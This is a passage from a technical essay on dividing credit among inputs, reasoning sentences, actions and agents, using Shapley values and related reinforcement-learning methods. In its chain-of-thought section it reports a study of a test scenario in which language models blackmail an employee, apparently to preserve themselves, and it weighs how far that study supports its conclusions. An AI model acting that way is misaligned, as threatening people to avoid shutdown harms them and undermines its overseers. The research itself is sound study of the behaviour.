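Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network received the same frame repeatedly. DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, but a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who call these "thinking steps", found that six raised the success rate by 4.7% and more than 16 lowered it slightly. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Bush and colleagues found that the plan they read from the memory became more accurate during five thinking steps.

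The agent also takes extra time without being forced to, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and that the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The extra time evidently mattered more than what the agent saw while circling.

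This raises a problem for the null-player axiom, because a repeated frame contains no new information but gives the network time to compute. In the earlier puzzle with two exits, suppose the green light stays in place, the payoff is the probability of going left, and the two puzzle frames are the players. A slow agent needs two steps of computation to find the exit, and a quick agent needs one. Either agent guesses if it hasn't found the exit.

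We can remove a frame by blanking it, which leaves the step in place, or by deleting the whole step, which makes the light come on sooner. We assume for now that the agent can keep working on a puzzle it remembers while the screen is blank.

| Agent and removal rule | Payoff with first frame only | Payoff with second frame only | Share of first frame | Share of second frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
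| Slow, frame blanked | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, step deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quick, frame blanked | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quick, step deleted | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The payoff is 0.5 with neither frame and 1 with both, so the shares sum to 0.5 in every row. For the slow agent, the second frame is a null player if we blank it, because the agent has already seen the puzzle. If we delete the step instead, the agent runs out of time, and the second frame gets as much credit as the first. Both results follow from the axioms. They differ because blanking removes only an image, while deleting the step also removes a chance to compute.

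Deleting steps doesn't show which agent needed the time. The two frames are interchangeable under this rule, so symmetry and efficiency give each frame half of the total, both for the slow agent, which needs both frames, and for the quick agent, which could manage with either. Similarly, if only the number of thinking steps matters, each of six steps gets one-sixth of the gain, even if the first five produced no gain until the sixth completed the plan.

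Blanking may also do more harm in a real network than in this example. DRC feeds the current frame into every round of computation, so a blank board might well disrupt the plan. The thinking-step experiments didn't test this, because they always repeated the real frame.

In all four rows the credit goes to frames, because frames are the only players. The efficiency axiom requires their shares to add up to the whole change in payoff, so computation gets none. We can fix this by treating the puzzle as one player, however often it appears, and the second step of computation as another. The slow agent needs both, so each gets 0.25. The quick agent doesn't need the second step, so the puzzle gets 0.5 and the step gets zero. These shares do distinguish the two agents, but to compute them we must be able to control the network's computing time separately from its input.

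### Sentences as players

Language models that write out a chain of thought before answering make some of their intermediate steps visible, and the sentences in it are natural candidates for players. Leo Gao's 2023 post *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* proposed dividing credit among parts of the chain. A commenter objected that Shapley values let players join in any order, while the order of words matters to a language model. Deleting a sentence also may not remove its influence, because later sentences may still repeat or build on what it said.

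Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model write the rest again. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, with an average length of 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the original sentence stayed. The importance of sentence S is

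$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when S is kept, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when the model instead writes a sentence T with a different meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero if they are identical.

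Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the highest importance. Calculations were the most common type of sentence but had much lower importance. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is written 110, not 0110, so the answer is 19. The model was on course to answer 20 until sentence 13, where it began converting the number to decimal. Its continuations from that point were correct far more often.

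An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. The test missed sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion, and it gave calculations the highest scores overall. Both results make sense, because a plan is of little use to a model that has to stop immediately. If the model can continue, it will probably do the calculation whether or not we credit the sentence that contains it.

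The evidence for planning sentences is fairly narrow and comes mainly from 20 chains of thought by one small model. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is weak support for the importance of any particular sentence.

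### Do these scores need to add up?

The importance scores in *Thought Anchors* do not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose one sentence raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 and the next lowers it back to 0.5. If we ignore the requirement that a replacement sentence differ in meaning from the original, their scores are about 0.51 and 0.37. These add up to 0.88, although the model is no more likely to be right than it was before the two sentences.

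Signed differences do add up. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used them to study how a model decides whether to interview a job candidate. A sentence's effect is the probability of "yes" after it minus the probability just before it. Over a whole chain of thought, these effects sum to the final probability minus the starting one. If the model starts with a 46% chance of saying yes, about the average in their test, and ends by saying yes, the effects sum to 54 percentage points. This method follows the strict time order described in the previous section, but uses reruns instead of blank frames. If either of two sentences would have been enough, the first therefore gets all the credit.

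Macar and colleagues averaged the effects of similar sentences across many chains to find out which considerations helped or hurt a candidate. They didn't use the total, so it doesn't matter for their purpose whether the effects in one chain sum to 54 points. A sum is useful for dividing up a particular change, but someone who wants to know which sentence to alter needs only the effect of altering each one. The Sokoban edits likewise show whether the agent follows the plan without dividing up a change.

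A more serious problem is missing an effect, which happens when the model restates an idea after we remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail an employee, apparently to preserve themselves. Across four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences about how to carry out the blackmail had larger effects.

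They conclude that self-preservation probably doesn't drive the blackmail. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because removing the sentences leaves the scenario in the prompt, and a model can act on a consideration without writing it down.

The choice of replacement matters here too. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or alternatives into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts mostly had small effects. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. A sentence the model would never write has the same drawback as a spliced camera frame. But a sentence the model wrote may also contain more than the intended doubt, such as the beginning of a different plan, which could explain part of the difference.

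Resampling takes a lot of compute because it uses 100 continuations per sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) instead keeps the recorded text and estimates how each part affects the log-probability of later parts, so the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. This is closer to a replay, so it is better suited to studying how the parts of a given text depend on each other than to finding out what the model would otherwise have written.

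### What information the plan rested on

A defender of input attribution can reply that a plan is computed from inputs, so it is reasonable to ask which ones. For the agent with the two exits, attribution over the whole sequence correctly identifies the puzzle as that input, though it doesn't show when the agent worked out the exit. For a Sokoban agent, we could treat the probe's reading of the plan as the payoff and the squares of the board as the players. The shares would then show which walls and boxes the planned route depends on. They would be only as good as the probe, and as the agent's own path shows, a probe can predict moves well without giving us much control over them.

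The reply works only if the attribution lets the plan change when the inputs change. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint had an effect and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the beginning of that chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

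The more of the text they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Late in the reasoning, the text already carried much of the hint's influence. An attribution that removed only the hint and kept this text fixed would leave out that influence, as it would with a frozen memory state.

Driving is an easier case, because some systems turn camera images directly into a planned path for the next few seconds. The plan is the output, so attribution can be applied to it without a probe. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of the input a plan depends on can be used to predict errors. They divided the images from six cameras into regions and ranked the regions by how well keeping them preserved the planned path and how much removing them changed it. A region's score is what it adds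 when it joins the regions ranked above it.

These scores add up too, but they come from a single order chosen by the search, so they aren't Shapley values. Yang and colleagues then discarded the total by dropping the signs and rescaling each map to sum to 1. They measured how concentrated each map is overall, how spread out it is within each camera's view, and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. They reasoned that a planner relying on one small area might be easily disrupted.

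They tested this on three planners with data from 150 recorded scenes. Across random splits of the scenes into fitting and testing sets, the three measures together had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. A randomly chosen plan with a collision got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one about 77% of the time. Scores based on the counts and positions of visible objects did this only 55% to 61% of the time, so the measures were not just detecting crowded scenes. Checking the 10% of cases with the highest predicted error would find about 40% of the worst tenth, four times as many as checking cases at random.

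This signal is useful but modest, and it doesn't show that the maps identify the cause of an error. The most informative measure differed between planners. Computing one map took between about three and 21 minutes, which is too slow for a warning in a moving car. The players were only regions of the current images, although one planner, BridgeAD, also uses its earlier predictions and plans. No car drove the planned paths, so the test could not include mistakes that become dangerous only after the car's movement changes its camera images.

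## Dividing an episode's return exactly among its actions

Attributions to frames and sentences divide up a decision. To measure how much an agent's actions contributed to its results, we need a different game, in which the players are the actions of one recorded episode and the payoff is the return. This is a form of credit assignment. Several methods produce numbers that add up exactly, but to different totals, because each compares the episode with a different assumption about what would otherwise have happened.

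A small game shows the differences. An agent first picks one of two doors, then presses one of two buttons behind it. Behind the skill door, one button pays 1 and the other pays nothing. Behind the lottery door, the agent gets a ticket on entry that has an even chance of paying 1 at the end, and the buttons do nothing. The agent makes both choices at random, and there is no discounting. It can earn 1 either by pressing the right button behind the skill door, which we call a skilled win, or by getting a winning ticket.

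### Skill, luck and the starting value

The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent expects from that state before it chooses an action. The advantage A(s,a) of an action is the expected return after taking it in that state, minus V(s). *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses these two quantities to divide an episode's return.

In a deterministic environment, an action leads to a certain reward and a certain next state, so

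$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the steps. Each value after the first appears twice, with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next, and cancels. If G is the return of the whole episode, what remains is

$$\sum_t\gamma^tA(s_t,a_t)=G-V(s_0)$$

The advantages add up to the agent's return minus the return it could expect at the start, by the same cancellation that guarantees efficiency for Shapley values.

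Chance breaks the sum. An advantage includes only the average value of the next state, and the state that actually follows may be better or worse. Pan and Schölkopf therefore imagine nature as a second agent, which picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Nature's moves have an advantage too, and this is the luck term:

$$B_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\bigr]$$

$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl[A(s_t,a_t)+\gamma B_t\bigr]$$

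With nature included, the sum is exact again for every episode. In the game with two doors, the starting value is 0.5 and the return divides as follows:

| Episode | Starting value | Choice of door | Ticket (luck) | Button | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled win | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lottery win | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery loss | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

This matches most people's idea of skill and luck. Credit for the skilled win goes to the button, and credit for the lottery win goes to the ticket. The choice of door gets no credit because an agent acting at random has an expected return of 0.5 behind either door.

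The choice of door is not a null player, though, because choosing the skill door gave the agent a button that worked. An advantage measures how an action changes the expected return when the agent takes it, before its later actions are known. In the terms used for observations, it credits players in strict time order, with all later actions drawn from the policy.

Symmetry therefore fails when each action is credited with its advantage. Suppose a safe pays 1 only if the agent presses the correct one of two buttons at each of two steps. An agent that presses at random has an expected return of 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after one correct press and 1 after both. The first correct press has an advantage of 0.25 and the second an advantage of 0.5, although both are equally necessary to open the safe. With ten steps, the last press would still get 0.5 and the first only about 0.001.

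The shares also depend on the policy. If the agent always chose the skill door and the right button, the starting value would be 1 and both advantages would be zero, so neither action would get any credit even though the agent performed perfectly.

In practice, nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Pan and Schölkopf estimate them by finding the values, advantages and luck terms that best satisfy the equation across many recorded episodes. Advantages must also average to zero over the policy's actions, as must luck over the possible next states. If the recordings cover every possible transition, only the true quantities satisfy the equation and both conditions. But the condition on luck requires the probabilities of the next states, which Pan and Schölkopf approximate with another learned model. An error in that model could move credit between skill and luck while leaving the total correct.

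### RUDDER and redistributed rewards

An earlier method, *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), divides returns to speed up training on tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Ordinary methods learn slowly on these tasks because they pass information about the reward backwards step by step or have to average over everything that might happen in between.

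RUDDER trains a recurrent network on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the agent picks up a key, the reward for that action is 0.5. A correction at the end adds any difference between the actual return and the total of these rewards, so they sum exactly to the return even if the network predicts badly.

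Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this contribution analysis and also considered integrated gradients for it. They preferred to use changes in the prediction because the alternatives use later parts of the episode to set an earlier step's reward, which can make the rewards noisy.

The new rewards preserve the optimal policy because every episode has the same return as before, so every policy has the same expected return. This is true even if the rewards go to the wrong actions. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method that spreads the return evenly over all steps, which also preserves the total but gives no information about which action mattered.

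A good redistribution leaves no expected future reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens when each step's expected reward equals the change in expected return from one action to the next. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward. Without discounting, that change is the advantage of the current action plus the luck of the transition just before it.

RUDDER therefore gives the same credit in both wins, even with a perfect predictor. The prediction is 0.5 after the choice of door and 1 after the button, so each action gets 0.5. Behind the lottery door, the useless button gets the credit for the ticket. This does no harm in training, because both buttons would get the same amount, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But the rewards would badly mislead someone who read them as an explanation of the episode.

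A predictor can also fail to credit the action that mattered if a later state records its effect. For example, once the agent is carrying the key, the network can detect this from the last frame and ignore the moment the agent picked it up. The cue lost credit to the memory of it in a similar way. RUDDER counters this problem by giving the network the differences between consecutive states.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games against PPO, the training algorithm it builds on. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and had higher final scores in 29, with PPO ahead in the rest. The gains were clearest in games with long delays between actions and rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come quickly, that its recurrent network handles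 very long sequences poorly, and that it can create spurious rewards.

### Shapley values for actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the full Shapley calculation to the actions of an episode. Their removal rule replaces an action with one drawn from a baseline policy. The baseline could be random behaviour, some fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, which they use in training. The environment then runs again from the start, as follows:

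- If the coalition replaces the action at this step, draw a new one from the baseline policy.
- If it keeps the action and the rerun is in the same state as the original episode was at this step, use the original action.
- If it keeps the action but the rerun is in a different state, draw an action from the agent's policy, since the original one belonged to another situation.
- If both the state and the action match the original episode, reuse the original reward and next state. Otherwise, draw new ones.

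Li and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step episode in which they replace actions 2, 4 and 5. The rerun leaves the original path at step 3, happens to return to it at step 4, and leaves it again at step 5.

The last rule is what they mean by sharing noise between the original episode and the rerun. If a coin landed heads in the original, it lands heads again as long as the agent does the same thing in the same place. They justify the method using structural causal models. In those terms, the rerun shows what would have happened in this particular episode rather than in an average one.

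For a coalition S, let v(S) be the expected return of a rerun that keeps the actions in S and replaces the others. Li and colleagues instead define their game as the return lost by replacing a set of actions, which gives the same Shapley values. Efficiency makes the shares sum to the actual return minus the expected return of a rerun that replaces every action.

For the two wins, with the random agent as its own baseline, the calculation gives:

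| Original actions kept | Return after a skilled win | Return after a lottery win |
|---|---|---|
| Door and button | 1 | 1 |
| Door only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Button only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Share of door** | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| **Share of button** | 0.375 | 0 |

In the third row, a new choice of door after a skilled win leads back to the skill door half of the time, where the agent presses the right button again and earns 1. Otherwise it enters the lottery with a new ticket worth 0.5 on average, so the average return is 0.75. After a lottery win, a new choice leads back to the same winning ticket half of the time, which earns 1, and otherwise to the skill door, where a random press earns 0.5 on average. The average return is again 0.75.

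We can compare the three methods on the same two episodes. "Left over" is the part of the return that a method does not assign to actions.

| Method | Skilled win: door | Button | Left over | Lottery win: door | Button | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RUDDER, perfect predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

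The shares in every division of a win add up to 1. In their own comparison of methods, Li and colleagues mark only RUDDER and counterfactual Shapley values as fully efficient, and Pan and Schölkopf's method as failing efficiency. That is fair if only actions may receive shares, but the shares in Pan and Schölkopf's method add up exactly to the return once the starting value and luck are included.

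### Four criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues say that causal credit assignment should meet four criteria:

- Causal admissibility: an action that does not affect the outcome gets zero.
- Causal power: an action that affects the outcome gets a share other than zero.
- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more likely under the baseline policy gets more credit.
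- Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

Causal admissibility follows from the null-player axiom, and the useless button behind the lottery door gets zero, but that zero depends on when the lottery is drawn. In the paper's opening diagram, the draw comes after the last action. Changing the button then means the state and action no longer match the original, so the rerun draws a new lottery result. The useless button gets 0.1875 after a win, as much as the door, and −0.1875 after a loss. Its average is zero, but the explanation of either single episode is wrong. The formal criterion is still met only because the model gives the two buttons separate lottery draws, which makes the button a cause of the result.

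Causal power can fail because positive and negative changes in the return can cancel. Their proof relies only on the facts that an action with an effect must change the return in at least one coalition and that all the Shapley weights are positive. Suppose the lottery door instead pays a certain 0.5, and the right button behind the skill door pays 2. A random agent chooses the skill door, presses the wrong button and earns nothing. Choosing that door raised the agent's expected return by 0.25 when its next action was still open, but lowered it by 0.25 with the wrong button fixed. These changes cancel, so the door's share is exactly zero, even though the other door would have paid 0.5.

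To illustrate the third criterion, suppose the agent has learned to press the right button behind the skill door 90% of the time. After a skilled win, the button's share falls from 0.375 to 0.075, because the agent would probably have pressed it anyway. The door's share rises from 0.125 to 0.225.

Li and colleagues also predict that the first action should receive more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and they report that only their method achieves this. For single wins by a random agent, their rules give the opposite: 0.125 for the skill door and 0.25 for the lottery door. Their prediction holds if we average the lottery over wins and losses, which reduces the lottery door's share to zero. It also holds for single wins once the agent presses the right button 90% of the time, when the skill door gets 0.225 and the lottery door gets 0.05.

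The choice to enter the lottery therefore still gets credit after one lucky win. This credit is a reasonable measure of whether the choice helped in this episode, since the agent would have had only an even chance of winning behind the other door, but it is a poor measure of whether the choice was wise. The choice's advantage, which is zero, is the better measure of whether it was wise.

### What the total depends on

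Both wins earned 1 under the same policy, but their Shapley shares sum to 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. The sums differ because of the shared noise. When the lottery win is rerun, the agent often finds the same winning ticket, which raises the expected return even without any of the original actions.

Changing the baseline policy also changes both the total and its division. For the skilled win:

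| Baseline policy | Share of door | Share of button | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Always the lottery door | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always the skill door and the right button | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues show the same effect in DoorKey, a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They computed shares for the 13 steps of one optimal episode. Against a random baseline, the shares were nearly equal, because one wrong step anywhere would usually ruin the episode. The shares were smaller for steps after the door was open, when even a random agent might reach the goal by chance. Against a baseline that always takes the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost nothing, because that baseline would have taken them too. The steps that this baseline could not reproduce, including picking up the key and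 unlocking the door, received equal credit.

Picking up the key at step 3 earned no immediate reward, but it got about as much credit as unlocking the door at step 8 under both baselines. This is a clear advantage over crediting actions in time order, which would have favoured the later steps in such a chain under a random policy.

The treatment of noise can matter even more than the baseline. In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe a game with one action, X, and one coin, U, each of which is 0 or 1. The return is 100U + X. They report that choosing 1 instead of 0 always has an effect of exactly 1. This is true if the coin stays as it landed, but their rerun rule draws new noise whenever the action changes, so it would toss the coin again. The effect would then be 51 after a lucky toss and −49 after an unlucky one. Both versions average to 1, and nobody could tell from recordings of the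 game which is right, because nobody sees how the same toss would have landed after the other action.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, concludes that changing the reference action, later policy, time horizon or links between random draws changes the quantity being defined. Comparing two actions from the same restored state gives a fair estimate of one such quantity if everything after the action follows the same stated procedure. Two such quantities may not be comparable even if each, summed over the actions, exactly equals the episode's return.

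### Preserving the optimal policy

Li and colleagues prove that an agent can train on the shares instead of the original rewards without changing which policy is optimal. With a fixed baseline, this follows because the shares sum to the return minus the baseline's return. The baseline's average return is constant, so subtracting it from every policy's score leaves their ranking unchanged.

In training, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. A policy earns as much on average as a rerun of itself, so the expected total is zero however good the policy is. The theorem therefore has to be applied one update at a time, with the baseline kept fixed while the agent changes.

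The theorem rests on a lemma about these updates, which make an action more or less likely according to the number attached to it. According to the lemma, attaching each action's own share gives the same average update as attaching the whole return, but the proof shows this only for the sum of all the shares. Behind the skill door, the right button's own share is 0.375, while its advantage is 0.5. The missing 0.125 is in the door's share, which rises when the agent then presses the right button.

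This is mostly harmless. When the agent is its own baseline, an action's average share equals its advantage multiplied by the average probability that the rerun is still in the same state when it reaches that step. For the button, this probability is 1 if the door is unchanged and 0.5 if the agent chooses again, so the average is 0.75. This average is positive and the same for every action in a given state, so it makes some updates smaller without changing which actions they favour, at least if the agent learns about each state separately.

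### Results on small tasks

Li and colleagues trained agents with a version of PPO that uses these shares. They compared it with ordinary PPO, RUDDER and several methods that evaluate actions in hindsight. A run counted as a success if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 in every state that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

Their SkillLuck task stretches the two-door game to 100 steps, with meaningless actions in between. Without extra noise, several other methods did as well as theirs or better. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method succeeded more often than all the others. Noise that is identical in the original and the rerun cancels when we subtract one return from the other, so the actions' effect is easier to see.

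These methods need extra steps in each episode because they also have to simulate a rerun. In SkillLuck, with one rerun per episode, they used twice as many steps in each episode as the other methods, but their agents needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

In Combinatorial Lock, the agent must make the correct choice at every step of a chain and gets no reward until the end. At any point it can take a shortcut that ends the episode for a little under half the full reward. Every run began with one recorded success, so the experiment tested whether a method could learn from it. Only Li and colleagues' method still worked on chains of more than ten steps, and all the others had failed by 15 steps. Their method also failed without a rule that replays the episodes with the largest shares more often.

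This success required 16 reruns of each episode, or 17 times as many simulated steps as the other methods used. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not come out ahead when total simulation is counted. It also became less reliable on the longest chains, where almost every rerun with several replaced actions breaks the chain and earns nothing.

The small number of reruns also affects efficiency. Their formula for estimating shares from one coalition gives positive weights to the replaced actions and negative weights to the others, and these weights sum to zero unless the coalition replaces every action. In a 100-step episode with one rerun, the estimated shares therefore sum to exactly zero more than 99% of the time, whatever the agent earned. The total is correct only when we average over many reruns. TimeSHAP always gets the total right, but its estimates of individual shares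 can be poor.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. All of these tasks are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work. So far, the evidence supports the method in environments that have long delays or a lot of noise and where reruns take little compute.

### Rewards for parts of a text

The same problem arises when language models are trained from human feedback. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives a finished reply a single score, and the language model has to learn which words contributed to it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this score among the parts of the reply by Shapley value. The players are words or word fragments in short replies, phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones.

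Cao and colleagues note that computing v(S) would ideally involve a rerun that keeps the parts in S and has the language model generate the rest again. To save time, they replace the missing parts with blank spaces and score what is left with the reward model. They also define the value of an empty reply as zero, regardless of the score the reward model would give it.

Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups, reduce the number of coalitions. To compute one phrase's share, the method varies the other phrases in the same group individually but includes or excludes every other group as a whole. The number of scores it needs then grows with the square of the number of phrases instead of doubling with each new phrase.

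The model receives each part's share of the score as a reward as soon as it finishes writing that part. The shares sum to the original score, so the optimal policy stays the same, as with RUDDER. But an early part's share depends on what the model writes later, and PPO, which Cao and colleagues use, credits each word only with rewards that arrive from that word onwards.

Suppose a reward model scores the two-word review "not bad" as 1 and "not good" as −1, and scores "good" alone as 1, "bad" alone as −1 and "not" alone as 0. The shares are then 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad" in the first review, and −1 for "not" and 0 for "good" in the second. The word after "not" receives 0 either way, although it decides whether the review scores 1 or −1. Training a model with PPO on these shares alone would give it no signal to choose the better ending. Cao and colleagues' formula can also keep part of the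 original score at the end of the reply, which would restore that signal.

Their experiments were nevertheless encouraging. They trained three fairly small models, with between about 0.1 and 7 billion parameters, and compared the usual single reward at the end with an even split over all tokens and with Shapley shares. The scores come from the reward models:

| Task | Reward at the end | Even split | Shapley shares |
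|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful replies | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

All three rewards have the same total and the same optimal policy, so neither property explains why their results differ. The even split helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. Shapley shares gave the best results on all three, presumably because they identify the important words more accurately and can be negative. In a favourable film review, for instance, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" received a negative share.

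The reward models' scores may exaggerate the improvement, because the agents were trained to maximize those same scores. When other language models compared the outputs, they preferred the Shapley-trained model's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its helpful replies 56.3% of the time. These gains are smaller but still worth having. The method also needs a reward model that can judge incomplete text, so it can't be used for tasks where a program checks only the final answer.

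### Rewards for a team of agents

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which divides credit among agents instead of words. One language model acts as both a planner, which splits a question into smaller tasks, and several workers, which complete the tasks by searching for information. Each agent's reward combines the team's success, the agent's own credit and a score for using tools correctly.

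The paper calls this credit Shapley-based, but a worker's credit is only its removal effect, which is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked. This is a replay, because the other agents' recorded work stays the same. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. As with the frames in the corridor, removal effects need not add up to the payoff.

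With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks of multi-step research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier method. On one of them, MuSiQue, it scored 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 for the workers only and 50.76 for both. Using removal effects as credit evidently improved training, even though they do not sum to the episode's return.

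SHARP also raised the proportion of workers with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the proportion with negative credit from 5.48% to 4.40%. Training rewarded these same credits, so this is weaker evidence of better teamwork than the benchmark scores are. About 83% of the workers still had zero credit. The paper suggests that much of their work could be redundant or neutral, but a removal effect cannot distinguish the two, because a worker gets zero both for finding nothing useful and for finding the answer at the same time as a colleague.

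## Counterfactual credit and blame that need not add up

Suppose an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door with it and earns a reward of 1. If it had skipped either action, it would have earned nothing, so each action has an effect of 1 and the two effects sum to 2. Now suppose the agent picks up two keys, either of which opens the door. Leaving either one behind would have made no difference, so each key has an effect of 0, although the agent needed at least one.

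The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases. This split is sensible if there is a reward of 1 to divide, for example between two workers who each fetched a key. It doesn't help someone decide which action to change, because it is the same whether a key is needed or is a spare that the agent could skip to save time. The effects of changing one action do show this difference, but someone who dropped every action with an effect of 0 would leave both keys behind when only one is spare.

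### Why training doesn't need a sum

Training an agent mostly means finding out which actions to change. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO assign a number to each action the agent took and make that action more or less likely in proportion to the number. The update is right on average if each action's number averages to its advantage, or to its advantage plus a constant that is the same for every action in that state.

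This argument doesn't require the numbers in one episode to sum to its return. The simplest method credits each action with all the reward that comes after it. In an undiscounted 100-step episode whose only reward is 1 at the end, each action gets 1, so the numbers sum to 100. They are right on average but very noisy, since every useless action in a lucky episode gets full credit. Three newer methods try to reduce this noise by using what happened later in the episode.

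### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work out how relevant an earlier choice was to reaching it. Their method, HCA, rewrites the advantage of action a in state x as

$$A(x,a)=r(x,a)-r^{\pi}(x)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\Bigl(\frac{h_k(a\mid x,X_k)}{\pi(a\mid x)}-1\Bigr)R_k\Bigr]$$

Here r(x,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state x, and r^π(x) is the average immediate reward under the policy. X_k and R_k are the state and reward k steps later. The new quantity, h_k, is the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given that it later reached X_k. The average is over all episodes that follow the policy from x, whatever their first action.

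By Bayes' rule, h divided by π is the factor by which taking action a changes the probability of the later state. This ratio is 1 if the action was irrelevant, in which case the reward drops out of the formula, and above 1 if the action made the state more likely. Multiplying by the ratio turns an average over all episodes into an average over those that begin with action a, so the formula gives the true advantage.

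The agent learns h by training a classifier that takes a state and a later state and predicts which action the agent took in the first. It also learns to estimate immediate rewards, and it learns a value function for episodes that it cuts short.

In the task with one key, suppose the agent takes the key with probability 0.5, then unlocks the door with probability 0.5, and collects its reward in the room behind it. Only an agent that did both can be in that room, so h is 1 and the ratio is 2 for each action. In a successful episode, each action gets a credit of (2 − 1) × 1 = 1, for a total of 2. These match the effects of changing one action.

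The average credit still equals the advantage. A quarter of all episodes succeed, so the average credit for taking the key is 0.25. Taking the key raises the expected return from 0.25 to 0.5, so its advantage is also 0.25. HCA can also credit actions the agent didn't take. Leaving the key gets −1 in a successful episode, which averages to its advantage of −0.25 over all episodes.

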